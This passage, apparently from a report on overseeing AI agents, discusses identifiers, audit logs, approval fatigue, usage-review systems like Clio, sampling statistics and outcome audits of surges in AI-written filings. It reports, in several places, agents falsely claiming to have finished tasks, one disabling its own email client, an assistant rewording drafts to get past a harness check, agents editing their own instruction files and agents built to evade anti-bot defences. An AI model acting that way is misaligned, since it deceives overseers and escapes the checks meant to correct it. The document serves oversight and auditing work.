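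| Tool mediation: the tools the agent acts through (action) | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Traces or monitoring | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Placement of checkpoints | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Three rows add up to 62 because the function did not apply to one document. "Partly visible" often meant that a document mentioned human review or rollback without explaining when the review took place or what the operator could undo. The only clear case of contestability was a general framework for designing contestable AI, which did not describe a working agent.

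This contrast comes partly from how Shi and DiFranzo chose their documents. Their sample was purposive, with documents picked for their detail about how agents run. Each document had to describe at least one mechanism through which an agent acts, which partly explains the high count for tools. Research papers also have little reason to describe complaints procedures, but the pattern was the same in the 17 other sources, of which 11 clearly described tools, one clearly described a checkpoint and none clearly described recovery.

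Thirty documents clearly acknowledged that agents affect third parties, but only one clearly described a way to challenge an action, a gap that is harder to explain away.

A purposive sample of public documents cannot show how many agents in use have these controls, or whether the controls work. A company may run a good complaints desk that it has never written about. Only one person coded the documents, so there is no measure of how often a second coder would have agreed.

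In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) started from products instead, and looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. They found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 entries, up from the 198 reported in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Most of the gaps are in safety, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) are blank, compared with about 8% of the other entries.

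Most of these agents have no published internal safety evaluation. AI labs publish safety information about the underlying models, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026), but an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and rules. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* identifies 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, of which only four have published safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

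Staufer and colleagues also relied on public information and did not test the agents, but they gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded at all, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The companies may have more safeguards than they publish, but most did not use this opportunity to report them.

### Identifying agents, watching them and logging what they do

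*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways for outsiders to learn where agents are at work and what they do.

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's output that shows an agent was involved and may specify which one. On a form submitted online, it could be a short header like those browsers already send. The identifier can point to an "agent card" that lists the user, the companies involved, the underlying model, the agent's permissions and any previous incidents. With identifiers, the hypothetical tribunal could count the assistant's filings without asking the operator. If a model turned out to misread photographs, the tribunal could also find filings from other products that use the same model. There might be many, since nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed depend on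 GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

Identifiers are easy to evade. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that users can often remove watermarks, and that people who run downloadable agents on their own machines bypass the operator. According to the AI Agent Index's *Updated 2025 Edition*, most of the agents it covers do not disclose by default that they are AI, and developers explicitly designed some of them to get past anti-bot protections and imitate human browsing.

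One remedy is for services to refuse requests that carry no identifier. A shop can do this more easily than a tribunal, which owes every driver a hearing. Even if the invented tribunal required identifiers on automated filings, a driver could paste the assistant's text into the ordinary form. The tribunal should therefore treat its count of such filings as a minimum.

In real-time monitoring, software checks what agents are doing as they do it, and flags or blocks problems. It suits clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on sending certain data. It can also combine information from many agents to detect a surge of requests that each look harmless. Because nobody has to store the activity, it appeals to businesses that want to keep their data confidential. However, it only catches problems that software can recognise at the time, which would probably not include an out-of-date photograph.

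Activity logs store selected inputs and outputs for later use, such as investigating an incident. The operator can normally see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, whereas a service such as the tribunal's website has access only to its own exchanges with the agent. Some harms take a long time to appear, so logs may have to outlast the agent that produced them. Chan and colleagues mention that a Google "no-logging" option kept logs for 72 hours. Logs kept for that long would be gone before a driver in the invented city learned the result of her appeal, which takes weeks.

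But storing records for longer reduces people's privacy. If agents do much of what people used to do themselves, the agents' logs also reveal what those people do. The invented assistant's records would show where and when thousands of drivers had parked, and some would mention a hospital visit or a sick child. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or operators could use such information for unjustified surveillance. Shi and DiFranzo treat "overbroad logging" as a failure in itself, because it can expose private messages, credentials and workers' activity to developers and auditors who don't need to see them. Only 9 of their 63 documents clearly addressed privacy or surveillance.

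Access tiers address part of this objection. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both how much detail people see and how many records they can open. People might see only totals, records without names, or records that identify the user. They might be able to open every record, only the results of approved searches, or only particular records requested for a compelling reason. In the invented city, the tribunal might receive monthly totals, a researcher studying errors might read appeals without names, and an investigator with a specific complaint might ask an independent adjudicator for one driver's file.

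Shi and DiFranzo add that each group's view should come from the same record and carry the same action number. Otherwise, what the operator tells the driver could differ from what is in the log. They would also set a retention period for each kind of action and keep records of disputed actions for longer. Records for a parking appeal might need to be kept for a few months after the decision.

Some of the conflict between protecting privacy and keeping evidence remains. A time and a place can identify a driver even without her name. Deleting records after a set period protects most users, but it will sometimes destroy evidence that a person needs because she discovered the harm late.

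### Records that an auditor can rely on

Keeping a log is not enough if an outsider can't reach a verdict from it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions for this:

- Action recoverability: an auditor can reconstruct what the agent did, including the details of each call to a tool.
- Lifecycle coverage: the record includes the surrounding steps, such as retries, blocked attempts and approvals.
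- Policy checkability: the auditor can determine whether the action complied with a rule.
- Responsibility attribution: the auditor can follow the chain from the user through each agent and tool.
- Evidence integrity: the auditor can tell whether someone has altered the record.

Operators can easily overlook lifecycle coverage, which means recording the attempts that led to an action as well as the action itself. Two of the invented assistant's filings may look identical even though the harness blocked the first draft of one and the assistant reworded it until it passed. An auditor who sees only the final filings cannot tell which appeal got around a rule.

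Nian and colleagues also consider rules that a machine can check, for which there are three possible verdicts: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to decide. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, the verdict must be "insufficient", however many entries there are. Suppose the rule is that the driver must approve each appeal before the assistant files it. If the log has no approval times, an overseer cannot tell from it whether the assistant obeyed. An overseer should therefore write the rules before deciding what to record. The result does not apply to rules that a machine cannot check, such as "every statement must be true".

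They grade integrity from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry contains a hash, a short code computed from the entry before it, so changing one entry breaks the links that follow. At level 3, a digital signature lets outsiders verify the record without relying on the operator's system. None of these levels makes the contents true, so the false statement about the sign would still be false in a signed record.

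Nian and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that such records are lacking but feasible. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects found 617 security weaknesses and classed 269 as critical. About 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These figures measure security and bear on auditing only indirectly, because a system with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

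The evidence on delays and false alarms is more direct. A program called Aegis checks each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and signs a record of the result. Aegis stopped all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible because a model takes seconds to respond. False alarms could be more of a nuisance. If each of the invented assistant's 5,000 filings needed ten tool calls, the same error rate would produce about 600 false alarms a month.

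The researchers also tested what an auditor can recover when logs are missing. Their method hides faint statistical signals in the text each agent generates, so that someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which part. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 22% to 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. That is too low to settle who was responsible. The method also has to be in place before anything goes wrong, and it cannot show whether an agent broke a rule.

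Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves, and they have not yet done a complete audit of a working system. Still, the timing result makes it hard for an operator to argue that good records would slow its agent down. Privacy is a stronger objection, which they acknowledge but do not resolve.

### Approvals and agents' own reports are weak evidence

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives reasons to distrust a log that an operator might point to, in which users approved every action. Users who face one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They are also trying to get their own work done, while the agent produces plans and results faster than they can read them. Even experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what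 it will do. This position paper draws on other people's research and gives no approval rates of its own, so it doesn't establish how often approvals are careless.

Fatigue depends on how many requests a person sees. A driver in the invented city who appeals once might read the form carefully, but an employee of a car-hire firm who approves 200 appeals a day probably won't. The two approvals would look the same in the log.

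Mitchell and colleagues suggest that careless approvals could also make agents worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of success and train on it, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking. The size of this risk is not yet known.

An operator can check whether reviewers are paying attention by measuring whether they spend longer on complicated actions, object less as the day goes on, and notice planted errors. But this is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could use the data to judge staff performance. Reviewers who know about the measurements can also game them, for instance by leaving a form open for longer. It may be better to make the job easier by grouping related actions, requiring approval only for those that matter, and giving reviewers breaks.

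An agent's own report that it has finished a task is even weaker evidence. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, file storage and unrestricted access to their own virtual machines. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. In several cases, agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed that they had not.

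In one test, a researcher who did not own the agent gave it a secret and later asked it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After she twice approved a drastic alternative, it disabled its own email client and reported that it had reset the account. The agent could no longer use its email, and nothing reliably confirmed that the secret was gone.

The researchers did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, and they aimed to show that such failures happen, not to measure how often. But even one such failure is enough to show that an agent's report can't be treated as proof. The Replit agent's wrong answer about the rollback is another example.

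The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could also edit the files that held their instructions and memory. An overseer should therefore look for records that the agent can't change, preferably ones kept by the system it acted on. In the invented example, a receipt from the tribunal is better evidence of a filing than a message from the assistant. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs of their actions.

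### Delegating work that someone can check

Another approach is to give agents only work whose results someone can check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, classifies tasks partly by how difficult and expensive it is to check the result. Someone delegating a mathematical proof need not trust the agent, because the proof is easy to check, but open-ended research is hard to check and so requires either a highly trusted agent or expensive supervision. The framework also calls for stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it.

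Their rule for applying this is "contract-first decomposition". According to *DelegateEval* (2026), if a task's result is too subjective or complex to verify, the task should be split repeatedly until a test, a formal proof or another suitable method can establish that each part is complete. Whoever delegates the work therefore has to decide what will count as proof of completion before the agent starts.

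For the invented assistant, "get this fine cancelled" might become four tasks. First, the assistant finds the notice, and the operator's software checks the notice's number against the city's records. Second, the assistant fetches a photograph, and the software rejects it if it is more than a month old. Third, the assistant drafts the facts of the case, and the driver confirms each one. Fourth, the assistant submits the form and obtains a receipt. The check on the photograph's date could have prevented the false statement about the sign.

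Choosing the most persuasive ground of appeal is harder to break down, because it takes judgement. Either a person has to review that choice or the operator has to accept some uncertainty. Human review is limited by "span of control", a management term that Tomašev and colleagues use for how many agents one person can supervise without becoming exhausted or missing too many errors. They give no number, since it depends on the task and the stakes.

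The rule also favours whatever is quick to check. A receipt proves within seconds that an appeal reached the tribunal, but the decision comes weeks later and depends on more than the assistant's work. The invented operator could therefore prove that it had filed 5,000 appeals without having any evidence of whether the drivers were better off.

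## Reviewing use across many users

The invented appeals assistant's action records cover 5,000 filings a month. Spending five minutes on each would take a reviewer about 417 hours, more than two people working full time could cover. The companies behind popular chatbots handle millions of messages a day, and reading them all would expose much of users' private lives to staff. Reviewers therefore use AI models to summarise, group and flag sessions, and read only a sample themselves.

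### Sorting conversations into groups

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built one of the best-documented systems for this. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it turns raw conversations into a map of what people use Claude for. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Applied to the invented assistant, the method would work like this:

1. A model reads each session and notes a few attributes, called facets. Software can count some of them directly, such as the number of messages. The model writes others as a short summary, for instance "the driver contests a fine because a sign was missing".
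2. Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the sessions into k groups around central points. The analyst chooses k, which can be in the thousands.
3. A model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description.
4. A model arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that "missing signs" and "hidden signs" might both come under "disputes about signs".
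5. An analyst explores the result as a map or a tree, and can colour the groups by language, growth or other attributes.

The method doesn't require analysts to know in advance what they are looking for. It is also cheap, at an estimated $49 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On artificial conversations about harmful topics, its accuracy fell to 84%, though the researchers suspect poorer test data explains part of the drop. People also compared 200 real conversations with Clio's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations, where the summary left out some of the user's requests.

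Grouping conversations can reveal harm that no single conversation shows. Clio grouped together a large number of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. The invented operator might notice that appeals about missing signs doubled in the week after an update, even though each appeal looked normal.

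### What privacy protection hides

Clio protects privacy in four ways. It instructs the model that summarises conversations to leave out private details, and gives the same instruction to the model that describes groups. It discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. Finally, a model removes any group descriptions that still contain private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested these protections on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. However, in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio and found that such layered protections can fail. They doubt that Anthropic's later privacy audit rules this out.

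Minimum group sizes also hide rare failures. If the invented operator discards groups of fewer than 50 filings, the ten false statements in an average month would be too few to form their own group, and would probably end up among hundreds of honest appeals about signs. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, however serious, and cannot prove that something is not happening.

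For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised employees can see these results, and the company does not automatically ban accounts for falling into a particular group. An overseer who hears that a review found nothing should ask which version of Clio the company used.

### Classifiers and their mistakes

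Once reviewers know what to look for, they can use a classifier, a model that answers a fixed question about every session. In the invented example, the question might be whether a filing states a fact that the driver never gave. Suppose the classifier catches nine of the month's ten false statements and wrongly flags 1% of the sound filings. It then flags about 59 filings, 50 of which are sound. A person can check 59 filings in a day, but an operator that published the raw count would report nearly six times the actual number of false statements.

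Someone also has to look at what the classifier doesn't flag. Anthropic used Clio to check its own safety classifiers this way. A separate model rated how worrying each conversation was, and staff looked for groups of conversations where the ratings and the classifiers' flags disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

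### What developers have measured

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study whether conversations with Claude could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. They took 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. The study found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such conversations every day.

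Sharma and colleagues checked both models against human labels. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human label. This test is lenient because it accepts a moderate rating for a severe case. The small model kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, so it discarded at least a tenth of the conversations the study was meant to find.

Evidence of actual harm was rarer. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and to have taken an action that conflicted with their values in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote may never return to say so. User ratings would not have revealed the problem either, because in a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average.

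Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined agents' actions using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. Claude judged each call from its context. About 80% of calls came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Manual checks found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure is probably too high.

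The 0.8% is a share of calls, and the share of tasks that include a hard-to-undo call can be higher. If the invented assistant makes ten calls per filing and only the submission is hard to undo, 10% of its calls are hard to undo, but every filing includes one. Agents that take many small steps also count for more in the sample, and software engineering made up nearly half of it.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in its own coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, though it acknowledges that they may be attempting harder tasks.

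Very low rates can depend on a handful of cases. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations from a single week and reports that about 0.002% violated its election rules. If that is a share of the whole sample, it amounts to about five conversations. By chance alone, the true rate could then be anywhere from roughly 0.0006% to 0.005%, even if every conversation was classified correctly.

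### How many filings to check

People can also estimate a failure rate directly by reading a random sample of filings. If each filing independently has probability p of being faulty, the chance that n filings contain no fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault, reviewers must read enough filings to bring that number down to 0.05. If one filing in 500 is faulty, n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.998, or about 1,500 filings, which would take 125 hours to read at five minutes each.

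The same formula gives an upper limit on the fault rate when a sample contains no faults. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the condition becomes np = 3. This is the rule of three, which says that if n randomly chosen cases contain no faults, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. If the invented operator found no faults in 300 filings, it could claim only that fewer than 1 in 100 are faulty, which still allows up to 50 false statements a month. To show that the rate is below 1 in 5,000, it would need 15,000 filings with no faults, which is as many as the assistant files in three months.

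This calculation assumes reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they miss half the faults, the sample needed to find a fault that occurs at a rate of 1 in 500 doubles from 1,500 to 3,000.

Finding a fault is also easier than measuring how common faults are. If a sample of 1,500 contained three faults, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 170.

### When one update causes all the faults

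The calculation fails if the faults share a cause. Suppose the invented assistant's filings are all sound except on the 20th of the month, when a bad update spoils all 167 of that day's filings. A reviewer who checks the month's first 1,500 filings, about nine days' worth, finds nothing wrong. By the rule of three, she would conclude that fewer than 1 in 500 filings are faulty, but the true rate for the month is 1 in 30. A much smaller sample spread over the whole month would probably have found the problem.

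Faults can also be concentrated among certain users. Suppose 100 of the month's filings come from drivers who write in Portuguese, and the assistant mistranslates ten of them. The overall rate is again 1 in 500, but a reviewer who looks at the Portuguese filings separately needs to read only a few to find a mistake.

| Faults in a month of 5,000 invented filings | Filings checked | Chance of finding at least one fault |
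|---|---|---|
| Independent, 1 in 500 | 100 at random | 18% |
| Independent, 1 in 500 | 1,500 at random | 95% |
| All 167 filings on the 20th | The first 1,500 of the month | 0% |
| All 167 filings on the 20th | 100 at random from the whole month | 97% |
| 10 of the 100 Portuguese filings | 100 at random from all filings | 18% |
| 10 of the 100 Portuguese filings | 30 at random from the Portuguese filings | 98% |

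Reviewers should therefore divide filings by date, software version and user group, and check some from each part. They should also decide whether to sample messages or whole conversations. As Tamkin and colleagues note, a random sample of Claude's replies includes long conversations more often than a random sample of conversations does. If the invented operator sampled messages, it would see too many drivers who had long conversations because they struggled with the assistant.

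If bad updates are the danger, the rule of three applies to the number of updates, not the number of filings. An operator would need 1,500 clean updates to show that fewer than 1 in 500 are bad. At one update a month, that would take 125 years. Trying each update on a few filings first is more practical.

### What session data leaves out

A session usually ends before its consequences are known. In the invented example, the driver receives the tribunal's decision weeks after the filing and has no reason to tell the assistant. Drivers who return may mostly be those who lost and want to try again, so a success rate based on their reports would be too low. To measure the rate accurately, the operator would have to match its filings with the tribunal's decisions, using the reference numbers in its action records.

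Anthropic had the same problem in its study of agents. It could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered were carried out, and it believes many apparent data thefts were security tests.

Session records also leave out the views of people who did not use the tool. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the beliefs most often at risk of distortion concerned what other people were thinking or feeling. If Claude tells a user that her partner is a narcissist, the partner is not there to disagree. The drivers who wait longer in the tribunal's queue do not appear in the invented assistant's sessions either, so measuring the effect on them requires data from outside the tool.

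When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, neither the developer nor an operator receives the session. An agent such as OpenClaw runs on the user's computer but may send requests to a model elsewhere. The model's developer then sees those requests, but may not see everything the agent does on the computer. Anyone who wants to avoid review can choose a local model, so published rates may miss some of the worst uses. Tamkin and colleagues add that a person can hide a harmful purpose by splitting the work into requests to several models.

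### What developers and operators can each see

Suppose the invented assistant runs on another company's model. That developer might notice the model misreading photographs in twenty different products, whereas the operator sees only its own product. But the operator can see the complete filing, the template, the tribunal's receipt and any complaint from the driver. The developer may see only separate requests. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to link requests to its public API into sessions, and cannot see whether a person later reviews the result.

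In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues propose dividing the work to reflect this. They write about fairness, but their reasoning applies more widely. They want companies that supply general-purpose models to disclose whom they supply. They want operators, who are closer to the people affected, to share information about their users and test for unfair results. In the invented city, neither company could properly assess the misread photographs unless they shared what they knew.

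The published Clio results already exclude business use, and developers may come to hold even less data about it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system for detecting misuse that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. An unnamed source in CNA's *Anthropic plans to change enterprise data retention policy, source says* said business customers will still have to keep the data for 30 days. CNA also reports that OpenAI has announced a system that looks for misuse without retaining customer data.

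These arrangements protect confidential information and are meant to catch problems such as cyberattacks and fraud. They are less suited to harm that appears slowly, because a driver in the invented city may wait more than 30 days for a decision.

### Companies reviewing themselves

Anthropic staff conducted or helped conduct all three usage studies described here, and Claude models did the rating in at least two. The studies are therefore monitoring rather than audits. A company may avoid questions whose answers could embarrass it, or leave the answers unpublished, and its models may overlook their own mistakes.

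Self-review sometimes produces unwelcome findings. Sharma and colleagues reported that moderate or severe potential for harm seemed to become more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though they could not determine why. This suggests that companies do not publish only flattering results, but outsiders cannot tell what companies chose not to study.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) concedes that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the companies' own questions. In a pilot that spring, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies, each using about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

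The researchers were only partly independent. Anthropic ran and paid for the data collection, left out business and API customers, and reviewed every group before sharing the results. The researchers could choose the questions and interpret the answers, but they had only aggregate data, so they could not check the summaries against the original conversations. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports a wider concern that AI companies influence independent reviews by controlling access and restricting publication.

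An outsider can test a company's review without reading any private sessions. In the invented example, an auditor could write 100 test sessions containing known false statements and add them to the sessions under review without sending them to the tribunal. If the review found only 60, the auditor would know that it misses about 40% of such faults.

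## Measuring effects on people who do not use the tool

In the invented city, drivers who write their own appeals appear in the tribunal's files but not in the operator's. An outcome audit therefore begins with the people a tool may affect and works back to the tool. The auditor has to decide whom to study, what to measure, which earlier period to use as a baseline, and how to estimate what would have happened without the tool.

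### Whom to study and what to measure

In the invented city, the obvious group to measure is the drivers whose appeals, 7,000 a month, are filed without the assistant. The audit should also include the assistant's users, since they wait in the same queue and some of them gain from the tool. Other drivers hear about the wait and pay a fine they could have contested. An auditor who samples appeals will miss these drivers, so she should sample from the city's list of fines.

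When a queue is growing, the most readily available statistic on waiting time is likely to understate how long a new case will wait. A tribunal can report the average age of the cases it has just closed, but those cases joined the queue when it was shorter.

Britain's tribunal for social security appeals shows how large the gap can be. At the end of June 2026 it had 129,000 open cases, 63% more than a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Yet the cases it closed that quarter were 37 weeks old on average, only three weeks older than the year before. The tribunal closed 31,000 cases in the quarter, and at that pace it would need about 54 weeks (129,000 ÷ 31,000 × 13) to clear its open cases. The same calculation for a year earlier gives about 36 weeks, close to the official average of 34. Someone who appealed in June 2026 may therefore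 wait about 18 weeks longer than someone who appealed in June 2025.

This estimate assumes that the tribunal takes cases in order and keeps up its pace. The Ministry also warns that its count of open cases may be about 5,000 too high. An auditor with access to individual files can make a better estimate by following people from the day they file, including those still waiting.

### Choosing the baseline

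Shipton (2025), in *‘Staggering’ rise in Ombudsman complaints*, reports that complaints to the Public Services Ombudsman for Wales, who investigates public bodies there, were 43% higher in 2024–25 than in the year before the pandemic. Haines, in *Watchdog ‘stretched to limit’ amid deluge of complaints*, reports a 10% rise in the latest year. If both count the same complaints, the total had already risen by about 30% before the latest year (1.43 ÷ 1.10 = 1.30). OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so chatbots can't explain any part of that rise that came earlier.

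The figures can also change a lot within a few months. Single claims to employment tribunals, which one worker brings alone, were 54% higher in October to December 2025 than a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*. Two quarters later, the year-on-year rise was 28%.

Sometimes the baseline period was abnormal. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies. In mid-2023 the Pensions Ombudsman's online form was unavailable, and a rush of complaints followed when it returned. An auditor who used the weeks of the outage as her baseline would find a surge that AI did not cause. She can guard against this by publishing the whole monthly series instead of a single percentage.

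### Eighty-four surges and what they show

The broadest evidence on agentic flooding comes from Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They looked for surges in the number or complexity of requests that strained a public service and that somebody had linked to AI. They searched the same 13 areas of government in 12 countries (the United Kingdom, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Estonia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, Brazil and Australia). Ten of the areas were public services, such as benefits, health and tax, and the other three were public consultations, complaints to regulators and requests for official information.

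A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that might be affected, and the first author kept 2,210 of them for a closer look. For each one, a model searched for evidence and filled in a standard record, and another model criticised the result, for up to five rounds. The first author then made the final decision. To stay in the dataset, a case had to meet three conditions:

- There was a plausible way for AI to make that service easier to use.
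- Official statements or another good source showed that demand had changed in a matching way.
- The government body itself, or a reputable outside source, attributed the change to AI.

Only 84 cases, fewer than one in twenty, met all three. They came from 11 jurisdictions. Courts and legal services were the largest group with 19 cases, followed by regulatory complaints with 10 and benefits with 9. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

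Schmitz and colleagues found that in 87% of cases, AI contributed by making text easy to produce, and people handled almost all the rest of the process. They found no clear evidence of agents navigating government websites. They count chatbots as agents, so their evidence mostly concerns tools less capable than the hypothetical appeals assistant, which also files what it writes.

Government officials attributed the change to AI in 58 cases. In the other 26, only outside sources such as news outlets and professional journals did so. Some German social courts, for instance, largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025.

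Annual volume figures exist for only 25 of the 84 cases. Schmitz and colleagues plot 12 series from 2018 to 2025, and some begin to rise before the release of ChatGPT. They state that their method does not support causal or quantitative claims about AI's effect, or claims about how common flooding is. Only one person reviewed the cases, and the search collected examples of surges without measuring how many services had none.

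They argue that the pattern is hard to dismiss, because so many sources in different countries would have to have made the same mistake independently. But officials follow the same news about AI, so their judgements are not fully independent. An overloaded office also has a reason to blame its workload on something outside its control. The Welsh ombudsman's legal director raised AI-written complaints at a committee hearing where, Haines reports, the office was asking for a 5.4% budget increase. She may well be right, but her statement is weaker evidence than a count compared with an estimate of normal demand.

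Recognising AI text in a request also does not show that AI caused the request. A person who would have complained anyway may ask a chatbot to write the letter, and the recipient sees only the chatbot's prose. Conversely, a form with short boxes may show no trace of AI even if the applicant would never have applied without AI. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions probably exclude many real cases and may admit some false ones. The dataset is most useful to an overseer as a list of services that deserve an outcome audit.

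### British counts and their rival explanations

In November 2026, the Guardian reported that British public bodies were struggling with AI-written complaints. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* repeats the Guardian's quotation from Hollie Wickens, a caseworker for a Labour MP: "Half the emails we receive are some form of AI". This is her impression of how people wrote their emails, and it does not show how many would have written without AI.

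The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates access to official information in the UK, has heard similar testimony. Its *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) reports that staff are seeing more requests, more complex requests and misquoted legislation, but gives no counts. Scotland's information commissioner also described unprecedented numbers of requests, which mySociety's *New ICO guidance* (2026) attributes to several factors.

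According to official counts, employment tribunals received 14,000 single claims in April to June 2026 and closed 6,100, leaving 70,000 open. At that pace, clearing the open claims would take almost three years. New social security appeals rose by 55%, from 30,000 to 46,000. Individual cases in early conciliation, the talks that normally come before a tribunal claim, also rose by 40% between July 2023 and September 2025, according to Acas' *Early conciliation and employment tribunal data for England, Scotland, and Wales*.

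None of these counts isolates the effect of AI. The October 2025 minutes of a tribunal user group, cited in Mondaq's *Employment Tribunal Claims Are Rising Rapidly*, attribute overly complex claims to AI use by people without lawyers. The minutes also mention more claims about whistleblowing and discrimination, and the article adds redundancies and greater awareness of rights as possible causes. Closures fell by 6% over the year to June 2026, so the queue would have grown somewhat even if claims had not risen.

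Immigration appeals, by contrast, fell by 21% over the same year, even though appellants had access to the same chatbots. Earlier, the Home Office's effort to clear old asylum claims had sharply increased the number of appeals. Demand at each tribunal has its own causes, which can outweigh any effect of AI.

Officials with similar jobs interpret rising demand differently. Complaints to England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman rose by 15% for a second year in 2024–25. In *Ombudsman publishes Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25*, chief executive Julie Odams attributes the rise to growing public need. Rosenbaum thinks it would be surprising if AI played no part, but he calls the evidence circumstantial and anecdotal. None of the dozen bodies he contacted seems to have formally analysed AI's role.

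More years of data won't necessarily settle the question. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Employment Tribunal Delays* (2026), the time limit for new employment claims rises to six months from 1 October 2026. From 1 January 2027, workers can claim unfair dismissal after six months in a job instead of two years, which the government estimates will protect another 6.3 million people. Anyone who simply compared 2026 with 2027 would attribute to AI claims that the new law made possible.

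### Designs that estimate the tool's effect

An auditor who wants to know the cause has to estimate what would have happened without the tool. She can choose among several designs.

| Design | What the auditor compares | What it can establish in the invented city |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after count | The same tribunal at two times | That waits grew, and when |
| Difference-in-differences | The change here with the change at a similar tribunal | The assistant's effect, if both tribunals would otherwise have moved alike |
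| Staggered roll-out | Cities that have the assistant with cities still to receive it | The effect, with less risk that a single local event explains it |
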